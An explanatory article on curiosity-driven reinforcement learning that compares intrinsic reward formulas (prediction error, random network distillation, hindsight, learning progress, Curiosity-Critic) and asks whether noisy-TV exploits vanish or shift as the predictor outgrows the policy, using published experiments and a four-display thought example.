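# Whether exploits of curiosity rewards vanish or shift as the predictor becomes stronger than the policy

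## Curiosity rewards, the noisy TV and what makes a predictor stronger

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment and observes what follows) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game or a 1 for reaching the exit of a maze. A curiosity reward comes from the agent itself. Alongside the part that chooses actions, the agent has a predictor, a learned model that forecasts the next observation, and a formula turns the success or failure of those forecasts into reward. This is meant to make the agent seek out things it has not yet learned. But researchers noticed almost as soon as they had the idea that an agent can sometimes keep collecting this reward while learning nothing, for example by watching random noise. The predictor can also be far larger, faster or better informed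 than the part that chooses actions, and it is not obvious whether this stops such exploits or only changes which ones work.

Researchers use curiosity rewards mainly because task rewards can be sparse. Many tasks give a reward only after a long chain of correct actions, which an agent acting at random almost never completes. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, started it in the room furthest from the goal, and gave it a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, the agent never reached the goal in any trial, so it never received a reward to learn from. When they added a curiosity reward, agents typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

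The curiosity reward is usually added to the task reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the formula as total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward is the curiosity reward, which the agent computes from its own experience and predictor, with no outside score, and β sets how much it counts.

### The reward loop

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, already set the procedure down as a step-by-step algorithm. In current terms it runs like this:

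1. The policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, receives the current observation and picks an action.
2. The predictor receives the same observation and the chosen action, and forecasts the next observation.
3. The environment responds, and the agent compares the real outcome with the forecast.
4. A formula turns the comparison into the intrinsic reward.
5. A training step adjusts the predictor so that it would do better on what it has just seen.
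6. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely.

The comparison in step 3 can be a distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the predictor assigns probabilities, the usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An outcome given probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprisal, one given 1/4 has 2 bits, and one given 1 has none. The formula in step 4 can use the error itself, how much the error fell, how much several predictors disagree, or how much a compressed record of the agent's history shrank. Some formulas need the error both before and after training, so step 5 comes before step 4, as it does in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026).

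Steps 5 and 6 work against each other. The policy seeks out places where the predictor does badly, but training improves the predictor there and the reward fades. Schmidhuber described the result as boredom, in which the agent loses interest in what it can now predict and turns to what it still cannot. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, counts this fading as a defect, because an agent whose intrinsic reward has decayed to zero has no further incentive to explore. But the fading is also useful, because it stops the agent from being rewarded indefinitely for what the predictor has already learned. An exploit is behaviour that keeps earning intrinsic reward while teaching the agent little or nothing about its environment.

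### The noisy TV

If the reward is the prediction error itself, the loop breaks wherever the error cannot fall. Schmidhuber noticed this in 1991. In an environment with real randomness, the predictor stays wrong about the random parts, so the agent keeps earning reward there even though its model has stopped improving. The best-known example is a television showing static. No amount of watching makes the next frame predictable, so an agent rewarded for bad predictions has an incentive to keep watching. A coin that the agent can flip repeatedly would have the same effect. Researchers call the television example the noisy TV, and any such source of randomness a stochastic trap. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent operates by remote control, creating the noise through its own actions.

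Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs some agents still came to reach the goal consistently. Those agents also had a task reward at the end of the maze, which gave them a reason to leave the television that an agent with curiosity alone would not have had. Seven years later, Hou and colleagues still called robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem.

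### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Predictions are poor both for static on a screen and for a room the agent has never entered, but only the room is worth exploring. Uncertainty about the static is called irreducible (or aleatoric) because it remains even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works, while uncertainty about the room is called reducible (or epistemic) because it comes from not knowing how the environment works.

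Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, make the problem precise by splitting the expected squared error of a forecast into a sum:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the spread of the outcomes around their true average. Bias is the gap between that true average and the predictor's average forecast over all the training histories it might have had. Variance measures how much the forecast depends on which experiences happened to be in the training data. One argument is that a curious agent should look for high variance, since that is the part of the error that more experience will shrink. But the agent observes only the total error, which combines all three.

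The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting, including the inputs and the class of models considered, and that changing the setting can turn one kind into the other. This matters for Bhaskara and Wang's method, which subtracts from the current error an estimate of the error that would remain after training had converged. For an ideal predictor, the remaining error is pure noise, but for a real one of limited size it also includes whatever that predictor will never learn. A stronger predictor may learn some of what a weaker one cannot, but it still cannot predict the noise.

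Calling uncertainty "reducible" also leaves open which data would reduce it. Young (2026) gives a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At location 0, where all the training data come from, every observation is a fair coin flip independent of the hidden bit. At location 1, the observation is the hidden bit. The predictor therefore has one bit of uncertainty about location 1, which a single observation there removes but no number of samples from location 0 can reduce. Young concludes that there are three classes of uncertainty: the kind that nothing removes, the kind that more of the same data removes, and the kind that only data from somewhere else removes. An agent's choice of where to look matters most for the third class.

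### Four causes of prediction error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a forecast can miss:

1. Too little data: the predictor has seen few similar examples.
2. Randomness: the thing to be predicted is itself random.
3. A model that cannot represent the answer. They call this misspecification, and it covers two rather different failures: either the predictor lacks a necessary piece of information, or the model class is too limited for the task.
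4. Imperfect training: a good solution exists within the model's reach, but the optimisation process does not find it.

Only the shortage of data makes prediction error a useful guide to exploration. The other causes contaminate it.

A stronger predictor can remove some of these sources of prediction error. Extra capacity fixes a model class that was too limited, and better optimisation fixes imperfect training. A stronger predictor can only partly make up for too little data. It needs fewer examples if it learns more from each one or starts with relevant knowledge, but it cannot infer an arbitrary fact it has never been shown. Error from missing information remains at any predictor size until a memory, another sensor or a well-chosen action supplies that information, and error from randomness always remains.

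All these errors reward the policy in the same way. Burda and colleagues point out in the maze study that a poor learning algorithm, an impoverished model class or a partial view of the environment can cause the same trouble as true randomness. A curious agent will get stuck on a deterministic machine as firmly as on static if the predictor cannot learn how the machine works. A stronger predictor can learn some of the things that act as noisy TVs for a weaker one, which is a reason to expect exploits to disappear as predictors improve. The coin is a reason to doubt this, because its flips stay unpredictable however strong the predictor becomes.

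### Three ways to outgrow a policy

"Stronger" can mean at least three things, and a predictor can have one without the others.

Capacity is how complicated a regularity the predictor can represent at all, which in a neural network depends mostly on its size.

Learning speed is how much the predictor improves with each new observation, compared with how quickly the policy changes. When Burda and colleagues scaled up their experiments, to as many as 1,024 parallel copies of a game, each policy update used more data. They kept the amount of data used to train the predictor at the level for 32 copies so that the intrinsic reward would not fade faster. Because the reward is temporary, a predictor that learns much faster than the policy may remove it before the policy has learned to reach it. This would hinder genuine exploration as much as it would hinder exploits.

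Finally, a predictor can be stronger because it knows more before its first observation or can do more computation for each forecast. Both let it get more out of the same data. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, notes that a practical predictor has to keep up with events on a fixed number of instructions per second. It therefore can't use a pattern that takes too long to compute, even if the pattern is simple to write down.

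The policy does not need to model what it is exploiting. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which every red box contains a new, easily learned pattern and every blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for improving its predictor needs only a very simple policy, "open the next unopened red box", which works without any model of what is inside. Bad behaviour can be just as simple. "Stay in front of this screen" is about as easy to learn as any behaviour, so a weak policy can keep earning reward with a very strong predictor as long as some source of reward remains within its reach.

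When the predictor becomes stronger than the policy, an exploit can vanish, persist or shift. It vanishes if its source stops giving reward and the agent returns to behaviour it learns from. It persists if the same source keeps giving reward. It shifts if the old source stops giving reward but the policy finds another from which the agent learns just as little. Reward at the old source falls whether the exploit vanishes or shifts, so distinguishing the two requires tracking where the agent goes next.

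### Four displays

We can compare the reward formulas by applying each to the same small invented case. An agent is in a room with four displays, A to D. At each step, it can look at one display and see an 8-bit symbol (one of 256 values), or it can open a drawer next to display D.

| Display | What it shows | What it takes to predict the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| A | The same symbol every time | A few looks |
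| B | Symbols that follow a fixed hidden rule | A predictor strong enough to learn the rule |
| C | Eight fair coin flips per look | Nothing is enough; every symbol has probability 1/256 |
| D | The output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator | The 256-bit seed printed in the drawer, and the means to run the generator |

Displays like A and C appear in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which contrasts an agent that always stays in the dark with one that sits before a screen of white noise. The paper treats both histories as uninteresting, because the dark is trivially compressible and the noise is not compressible at all.

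Display B closely resembles real experiments. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on number generators built for everyday computing rather than for secrecy. Such a generator stores a hidden 16-bit number. At each step it multiplies that number by a constant, adds another constant, keeps the remainder after division by 65,536, scrambles the bits and outputs 8 of them. The larger transformers predicted the sequence almost perfectly after 128 symbols, while smaller ones needed about twice as many. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports success on simpler generators, which skip the scrambling, given enough capacity and varied enough training data.

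Real small models could therefore still succeed, only more slowly, so display B exaggerates by ruling them out entirely. The experiment also mixes two senses of strength. The transformers had already trained on about a million other sequences, some 540 million symbols in all, from generators of the same family with different constants. The figure of 128 counts only how much of a new sequence they then needed to see.

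The difficulty of such a rule can also increase gradually. Tao and Barkeshli found that the number of symbols needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of the number of hidden states. This gives 128 symbols for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state, the largest they tried. If the trend continued to the 128-bit state of the default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, reaching that accuracy would take 2^63 symbols, or about nine billion billion.

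Display D is designed to be hard to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the cryptographic definition. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long output that no algorithm running in time polynomial in the seed's length can distinguish from real coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. These generators exist if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), and modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

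After 1,000 looks at D, the agent has seen 8,000 bits. Their Shannon entropy, which ignores computing time, is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the information content is close to the full length of the output, here nearly 8,000 bits. (The theorem is about seeds of growing length, so applying it to a fixed 256-bit seed is a practical reading.) No feasible test can therefore tell D from C without the seed. The seed would fit into 32 symbols, and a predictor that has it can calculate every later symbol on D, provided it can run the generator. Seeing the seed doesn't help a network that cannot do this.

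D's uncertainty is therefore reducible, unlike C's. The drawer plays much the same role as location 1 in Young's example, since a realistic predictor can't reduce the uncertainty by watching the screen but can resolve it with one look in the drawer. However, the ordinary data in Young's example contain no trace of the hidden bit, whereas D's symbols are enough to identify the seed given unlimited computing time. An observer with that much time could try all 2^256 seeds, and after 40 looks almost certainly only one would still fit.

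## Prediction error as reward: noise is what remains when everything else is learned

The simplest curiosity reward is the prediction error itself. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed it, and Bhaskara and Wang give the formula as

reward = ‖ŝ − s′‖

where ŝ is the predictor's forecast of the next state, s′ is the state that actually follows, and the bars mean the straight-line distance between them. Later work often starts from surprisal instead. In their maze study, Burda and colleagues define

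reward = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and φ is a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The two forms are closely related. If the predictor always puts a bell curve of the same width around its forecast, the surprisal is just the squared distance, rescaled and shifted by constants. Burda and colleagues used the squared distance in practice.

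### What the reward converges to

Averaged over everything that might happen next, surprisal splits into two parts:

expected reward = entropy of the next observation + divergence of the forecast from the truth

The entropy is the average surprisal of an observer who knows the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra surprisal that comes from having the probabilities wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the truth. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which depends only on the environment. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) therefore note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that even with infinite experience, the reward converges to the entropy of the next observation given the state and action, rather than to zero.

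This limit assumes that the predictor can represent the true probabilities and that training finds them. Otherwise, some divergence remains, and the agent keeps earning reward for it. Improving the predictor removes only this divergence, not the entropy. Burda and colleagues conclude that with a perfect predictor, the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

### The displays under raw prediction error

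The table shows how many bits of reward the agent earns per look at each of the four displays once the predictor has learned everything it can. The last column assumes the predictor has the seed from the drawer and can run D's generator.

| Display | Weak predictor | Predictor that can learn B's rule | Same predictor, with D's seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (hidden rule) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
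| C (coin flips) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D (pseudorandom) | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose the agent looks at each display equally often. The total reward per round of four looks is 24 bits with the weak predictor, 16 with the stronger one, and 8 once the predictor has the seed. The coin flips on C contribute 8 bits in every case, so their share of the reward rises from a third to a half and then to all of it.

With the weak predictor, B is an exploit, because the agent can earn reward from watching it forever without learning anything. The stronger predictor learns B's rule. If that takes 128 looks, as it did for the larger transformers in Tao and Barkeshli's experiment, the agent earns at most about 1,000 bits from B. C gives as much reward over the same 128 looks and continues to give it afterward. An agent that had settled on B therefore moves to C or D, where it learns nothing, so the exploit on B has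 shifted. The exploit on C already existed with the weak predictor, and it persists.

The reward is the same on C and D, but the 8 bits have different origins. On C they are entropy. Once the agent has seen enough symbols on D to determine the seed, the 8 bits there are nearly all divergence, which no feasible amount of computation can remove without the drawer.

Raw prediction error also gives the agent little reason to open the drawer. The seed is 256 bits long, so reading it earns at most 256 bits, once, the same as 32 looks at C. If the predictor can then run the generator, D yields no more reward. In a room without C, an agent maximising its long-run reward would do better to leave the drawer shut.

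A stronger predictor does reduce the reward from noise in one respect. A poor predictor can be overconfident about coin flips. If it gives one symbol a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255, the agent earns about 9 bits per look at C on average. Better calibration lowers this to a minimum of 8 bits.

Normalizing the intrinsic reward, a common practice, can also undo some of the benefit of a fall in its total. Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of how much its discounted sum varies, which keeps its scale steady during training. If the learnable part of the reward fades, the divisor shrinks too, so the remaining noise becomes larger relative to the task reward.

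### Noise in pixels

With squared error, the reward depends on how different the possible outcomes look as well as on how uncertain they are. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda and colleagues, reports an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, played with "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not know whether one more step would take it across. That uncertainty is at most one bit, but the rooms look so different that a wrong guess gives a large error. The agent's final mean score was 400, against 2,497 for one trained on the game score alone.

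Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a cleaner test, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows 200 pixels set by new coin flips at every visit. The best forecast for a coin-flip pixel is 1/2, which is always off by 1/2, so no predictor can get its average error on the right half below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

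The agent started on the boundary and took 35,000 steps. With raw prediction error as its reward, it had almost stopped visiting the left half, where everything was learnable, within the first few thousand steps. Its predictor finished with an average error of 7.11 on that half, about the same as guessing 1/2 for every pixel. An agent that moved at random finished with an error of 2.35. All the methods used the same predictor architecture, so the experiment isolates the effect of the reward. It does not test a larger predictor, but no predictor could have lowered the error on the right half, where this agent spent its time.

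### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

One fix is to remove the noise from what the predictor has to predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose positions are practically impossible to predict but make no difference to the agent. The paper sorts the causes of change in an observation into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things it doesn't control that don't affect it. A good set of features would keep the first two and drop the third, which includes the leaves.

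They get their features from an inverse-dynamics model, which works backwards from observations to actions:

1. An encoder turns the observations before and after an action into two lists of features.
2. A second network receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took.
3. Training adjusts both networks to improve the guess, so there is no pressure on the encoder to keep details that say nothing about the action.
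4. A separate forward model takes the earlier features and the action and predicts the later features. Its squared error is the intrinsic reward.

To test this, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a 3D maze. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still learned to reach the goal in most runs. A version that predicted raw pixels struggled, though it had managed the same maze without the noise. None of the agents rewarded with random numbers reached the goal, so the benefit did not come merely from adding variation to the reward.

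On the four displays, this repair removes too much. If the agent can tell the displays apart by position, the inverse model can work out from position alone which one the agent chose to look at. The features can therefore drop the symbols on C, which removes the reward for watching coin flips. But they can also drop the symbols on B, and then the agent earns nothing for learning B's rule, however capable its forward model is. In the maze study, Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-dynamics features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

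### A television with a remote control

Inverse-dynamics features have a second weakness when the agent's own actions produce the noise. This was the case in Burda and colleagues' maze, where the agent could change the channel on a television. They added the television because they had not seen the noisy-TV problem in their game experiments.

They tried two kinds of features, inverse-dynamics features and random features, which come from a network left at its random starting weights. The television slowed learning with both. The failure of random features is unsurprising, since nothing in them filters out the picture on the screen. The failure of inverse-dynamics features is more informative, because they had worked despite a large patch of noise in Pathak and colleagues' test.

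The remote control probably explains this. To infer that the agent changed the channel, the inverse model has to detect that the picture is different. The encoder processes the two observations separately, so the features of each must carry some information about which picture is showing. The forward model can't predict that information for the next channel, because the channel is random. The filter lets this noise through because it is evidence about the agent's action.

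Experiments by Hou and colleagues in 2025 fit this explanation. They ran a variation on the television test in a 3D maze with three rooms and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Every method they compared with their own covered less of the maze with noise, especially when the agent could trigger it.

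Hou and colleagues also used MountainCar, a simple driving task, and added a control that froze the car and showed random numbers. Agents with inverse-dynamics features covered 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this control but only 13% with it, the largest fall among the seven methods tested.

In the driving task and the photograph version of the maze, the agent can always reach the noise with one action. It doesn't have to find a television or stay in front of it, so even a very limited policy can learn the exploit.

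An attraction to unpredictable images can also help by accident. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a curious agent that played the Atari game Bowling better than agents trained on a capped version of the score. The suggested reason is that the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, which gave the agent an incentive to bowl strikes.

### Predicting a fixed random network

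Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced later in 2018, changes the question that the predictor has to answer. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network receives the same observation and learns to reproduce the target's output, and the reward is the squared difference:

reward = ‖predictor(x′) − target(x′)‖²

The predictor receives x′, the observation that has just arrived, so it no longer has to forecast anything. Its target is a fixed function of x′, which removes randomness from the target, and the predictor can represent that function because it has the same architecture as the target network. The remaining error comes mostly from too little data, so it is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as similar ones accumulate.

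In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that had moved back and forth between two rooms used random features of the next observation, so Burda and colleagues could switch it to distillation and keep the rest of the method fixed. The switch raised the mean score from 400 to 8,152. OpenAI called the distillation method "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

Distillation can still reward noise when the observation itself is noisy. Bhaskara and Wang tested it on their grid with two different inputs. With the agent's row and column as input, the final error on the learnable half was 2.22, slightly better than moving at random. With the 200 pixels as input, the error was 6.84, nearly as bad as with raw prediction error. Each new pattern of coin flips produced a new image, so the agent could keep earning reward for novelty on the noisy half.

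Jarrett and colleagues saw the same weakness in a small maze. With distillation, the agent still explored the whole maze when obstacles moved at random. It did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, and much worse when it could make the pixels appear by doing nothing.

How much this matters depends on how many different images the noise can produce. C can show only 256 symbols, and an agent would see all of them after about 1,570 looks on average. With repetition they all become familiar, and the reward fades even though the next symbol is still unpredictable. A screen of 200 random pixels has 2^200 possible images, so in practice it never repeats one, and the predictor must learn to copy the target on static it has never seen.

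The distillation reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent has learned B's rule. The reward for B fades once its symbols are familiar, even if the agent can't predict which one comes next.

An agent can keep returning to rare events even without noise. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that these dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

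### If the copy were perfect

A stronger distillation predictor might learn to copy the target on noisy images, which would end the noisy-TV exploit. But if it copied the target perfectly on every input, the reward would be zero everywhere, including in rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues raise this objection themselves and note that a perfect copy certainly exists, since the target network is one.

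Their answer is that ordinary training doesn't find a predictor that copies the target everywhere. They trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit, and tested it on new images of that other digit. The error was high when the predictor had seen few examples of that digit and fell as the number grew, so seeing zeros had not been enough to teach it to copy the target everywhere.

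This was one small experiment, but there is now some theory behind it. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, analyse what happens when the networks become infinitely wide and training runs to completion. In this limit, the error that remains at an observation x works out as

final error at x = initial error at x − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ × (initial errors at X)

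where X is the set of observations used in training. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. If x is in the training set, the two terms cancel and the error is zero. If x has nothing in common with the training set, K(x, X) is close to zero and the initial error stays almost as it was. The predictor and the target start as two independent random functions, and training brings them together only on and around what the agent has seen.

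Even infinite capacity therefore doesn't produce the perfect copy on its own. Zanger and colleagues also prove that half the mean squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks, which ties distillation to ensemble disagreement. However, real networks learn new features during training and networks in this limit don't, so a real network might generalise further than the theory predicts.

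Prior knowledge could produce a perfect copy more directly, since a predictor that started with the target's weights would have no error. A sufficiently powerful learner might also work out the weights from examples, because the target is a fixed rule, much like the one behind display B. The designer could try to prevent this by making the target too complicated for the predictor to represent. But then some error would remain however often the agent saw the same observation, and distillation was meant to avoid this kind of permanent reward.

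### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues still use a predictor of what happens next, but they also give it information inferred from the outcome. In their example, someone bets that a hidden die roll will be a six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die showed 1 to 5, which fully explains it. Someone who didn't know the rules of the game could not explain the loss this way and would have something to learn from further bets.

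The method turns this into a reward with three networks:

1. A generator sees the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a hindsight code z, which is meant to hold whatever was unpredictable.
2. A reconstructor receives the state, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the outcome.
3. A critic estimates how much z depends on the state and action.

The reward is the weighted reconstruction error plus the dependence that the critic detects. Without the second term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z, so reconstruction would be perfect everywhere and the agent would never earn a reward. The penalty for dependence limits z to what nobody could have predicted from the state and action. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight, this reward is never smaller than the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. If the networks can represent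 the truth and training finds the best solution, the reward also falls to zero, even where there is noise.

Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, an earlier method that rewards prediction error in learned features. In the small maze where doing nothing produced random pixels, plain BYOL-Explore got stuck doing nothing almost immediately. The hindsight version explored as well as it did without the noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no reward from the game, plain BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. These results come from three runs each.

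On display C, z can hold the eight coin flips. They don't depend on anything the agent knew beforehand, so the penalty is zero, the reconstruction is perfect, and the agent gets no reward for watching. The critic's strength matters on display B, where symbols depend on earlier ones. A strong critic will penalize z for simply containing the next symbol, so the agent gets reward until the reconstructor has learned the rule. A critic too weak to detect the pattern will leave the symbol unpenalized, as if it were noise. This is consistent with Jarrett and colleagues' proof that their practical estimate of the dependence can be lower than the true value but not higher.

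With raw prediction error, a weak predictor makes B an endless source of reward. With hindsight, a weak critic can have the opposite effect and remove B's reward before the agent has learned its rule. Strengthening the critic fixes this for B but not for D, because no feasible critic can distinguish D's symbols from coin flips without the seed. The agent would stop watching D, as it should, but its reward there would not indicate that the seed was in the drawer.

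## Learning progress as reward: paying only for error that can still fall

Distillation and hindsight both change what the predictor has to predict. Another approach keeps the ordinary forecast and rewards the agent when the forecast improves. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and its simplest form is one-step learning progress:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

On display A, the error falls to zero within a few looks, and the reward disappears with it. On display C, more looks don't improve the forecast, so the reward should be zero. A predictor that never changes makes no progress, so its reward is zero everywhere. *Subjective functions* (2025) presents the switch from rewarding error to rewarding improvement as an important insight of early curiosity research. The main difficulty it lists is that errors measured on raw sensory data can be very noisy.

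### Measuring progress on the sample just learned

The formula doesn't specify which observation to measure the two errors on. Measuring them on the observation the predictor has just trained on takes the least compute, but rewards noise.

Display C shows coin flips, coded as 0 or 1. The predictor starts with a forecast of 0.5, the best possible, and each update moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest flip. If the flip is 1, the forecast rises to 0.55 and the squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. The agent receives the difference, 0.0475, as its reward, and by symmetry a 0 would give the same reward. But the update has made the forecast slightly worse, raising its average squared error on the next flip from 0.25 to 0.2525.

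Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, met this problem when they used learning progress to choose which task a network should train on next. For small updates, the average drop in error on the training sample works out as

average drop = step size × (‖average gradient‖² + variance of the gradient)

The gradient is the rate at which the error on a sample changes with the network's weights. The first term is real progress on the task. The second is a bonus for tasks whose samples would change the weights in different directions, as coin flips do.

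Graves and colleagues also tried measuring both errors on a second sample from the same task. In the coin example, the reward is then +0.0475 if the second flip matches the first and −0.0525 if it doesn't. The average reward is −0.0025, which equals the true change, so this removes the bias. However, each individual reward is about twenty times larger in magnitude than the average.

The bias also grows with the predictor's learning speed. If each update moved the forecast halfway to the latest flip, the first reward would be 0.1875. A predictor that memorises each observation at once would move the forecast all the way, leaving no error after the update, so the one-step progress reward would equal the raw prediction error.

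Slowing the predictor down on noise reduces the reward for noise. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 rewards in a test where each action reveals a number from a different source. Some sources are easy to predict, some are unlearnable, and some drift over time. They found that simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the change in a predictor's weights, can work well if each predictor learns more slowly when it can't make progress. A predictor that estimates coin flips by averaging all the flips so far slows down automatically. After 1,000 flips, its reward per flip is only about 0.0005.

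### Progress over a longer window

Comparing the current predictor with a much older version makes real progress easier to see. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, found that storing many old copies of a network took too much memory, so they kept one extra copy and updated it slowly:

old weights ← 0.9995 × old weights + 0.0005 × current weights

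The old copy is a running average over roughly the last 2,000 updates. The reward is the old copy's error on a new observation minus the current predictor's error on the same observation.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated room where the agent could only turn to look around. Spheres surrounded it. Some stayed still or moved back and forth, some moved at random, and some behaved like animals or people, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. In the noisiest version, three of the four quadrants contained random movement. They scored each agent by the inverse of its final prediction error, relative to an agent that looked around at random. The long-window agent scored 13.8 (standard error 5.3), the one-step agent 2.5 and an agent rewarded for raw error 0.59. The plots use only the best five of ten runs.

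The one-step agent was not drawn to noise, but in seven of eight settings its attention was about as undirected as the random agent's. Kim and colleagues explain that the one-step agent's two versions of the predictor were often too similar to give a useful signal.

If the window is too short, the agent may leave a difficult pattern before the predictor has started to learn it. If it is too long, the agent keeps earning reward after the predictor has stopped improving, because the old copy takes time to catch up.

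### Subtracting predicted noise

Instead of comparing two versions of the predictor, an agent can estimate how much of its error is noise and subtract that. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, use a network with two outputs, a forecast of the next observation and a variance, which says how far off the forecast is likely to be. The reward is

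reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

where η sets how much of the variance to subtract. For each part of the observation, training minimises

squared error / variance + λ × log(variance)

A larger variance shrinks the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the best variance to predict is the average squared error, so the reward for pure noise averages zero once the network has learned to predict it. A smaller λ makes the network predict larger variances.

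The method's resistance to noise depended on λ in a grid of rooms where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. With λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and re-enters. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting inverse-dynamics features kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict either. Subtracting the predicted variance stopped this behaviour. The score alone would not have revealed the exploit. In an earlier version of the work, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noted that the trapped agent scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car.

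They acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove the noise exactly, and that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar observations. The unreliable estimates are a serious limitation for a curious agent, which is supposed to look for such observations.

### Curiosity-Critic: subtracting the final error

Bhaskara and Wang begin with a reward computed after each training step. It sums the change in the predictor's error over every transition the agent has visited so far, where a transition is a state, an action and what followed. Computing this directly would mean running the predictor on the whole history at every step.

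Over a complete run, however, most of the terms cancel. A transition visited at step 10 contributes its error at step 10 minus its error at step 11, then its error at step 11 minus its error at step 12, and so on. Only the first and last errors remain, so each visit contributes

reward = error now − error at the end of training

This is exact if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The agent can't know the final error during training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

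1. The predictor makes a forecast, and the agent measures its error.
2. The predictor takes one training step on the observation.
3. The agent measures the updated predictor's error on the same observation.
4. The critic trains to predict this second error from the state and action alone.
5. The reward is the first error minus the critic's estimate.

Earlier curiosity rewards correspond to cruder estimates of the final error. Setting the estimate to zero makes the reward raw prediction error, which would be right if the predictor could eventually learn everything perfectly. Using the error just after the current update makes the reward one-step progress. The critic in effect averages many such errors, and it can generalise between similar states.

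Bhaskara and Wang tested the critic on their grid, where one half is learnable and the other shows coin flips. The table gives the average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps and how much time the agent spent there late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| True final error known | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
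| Distillation, position as input | 2.22 | 52.8% |
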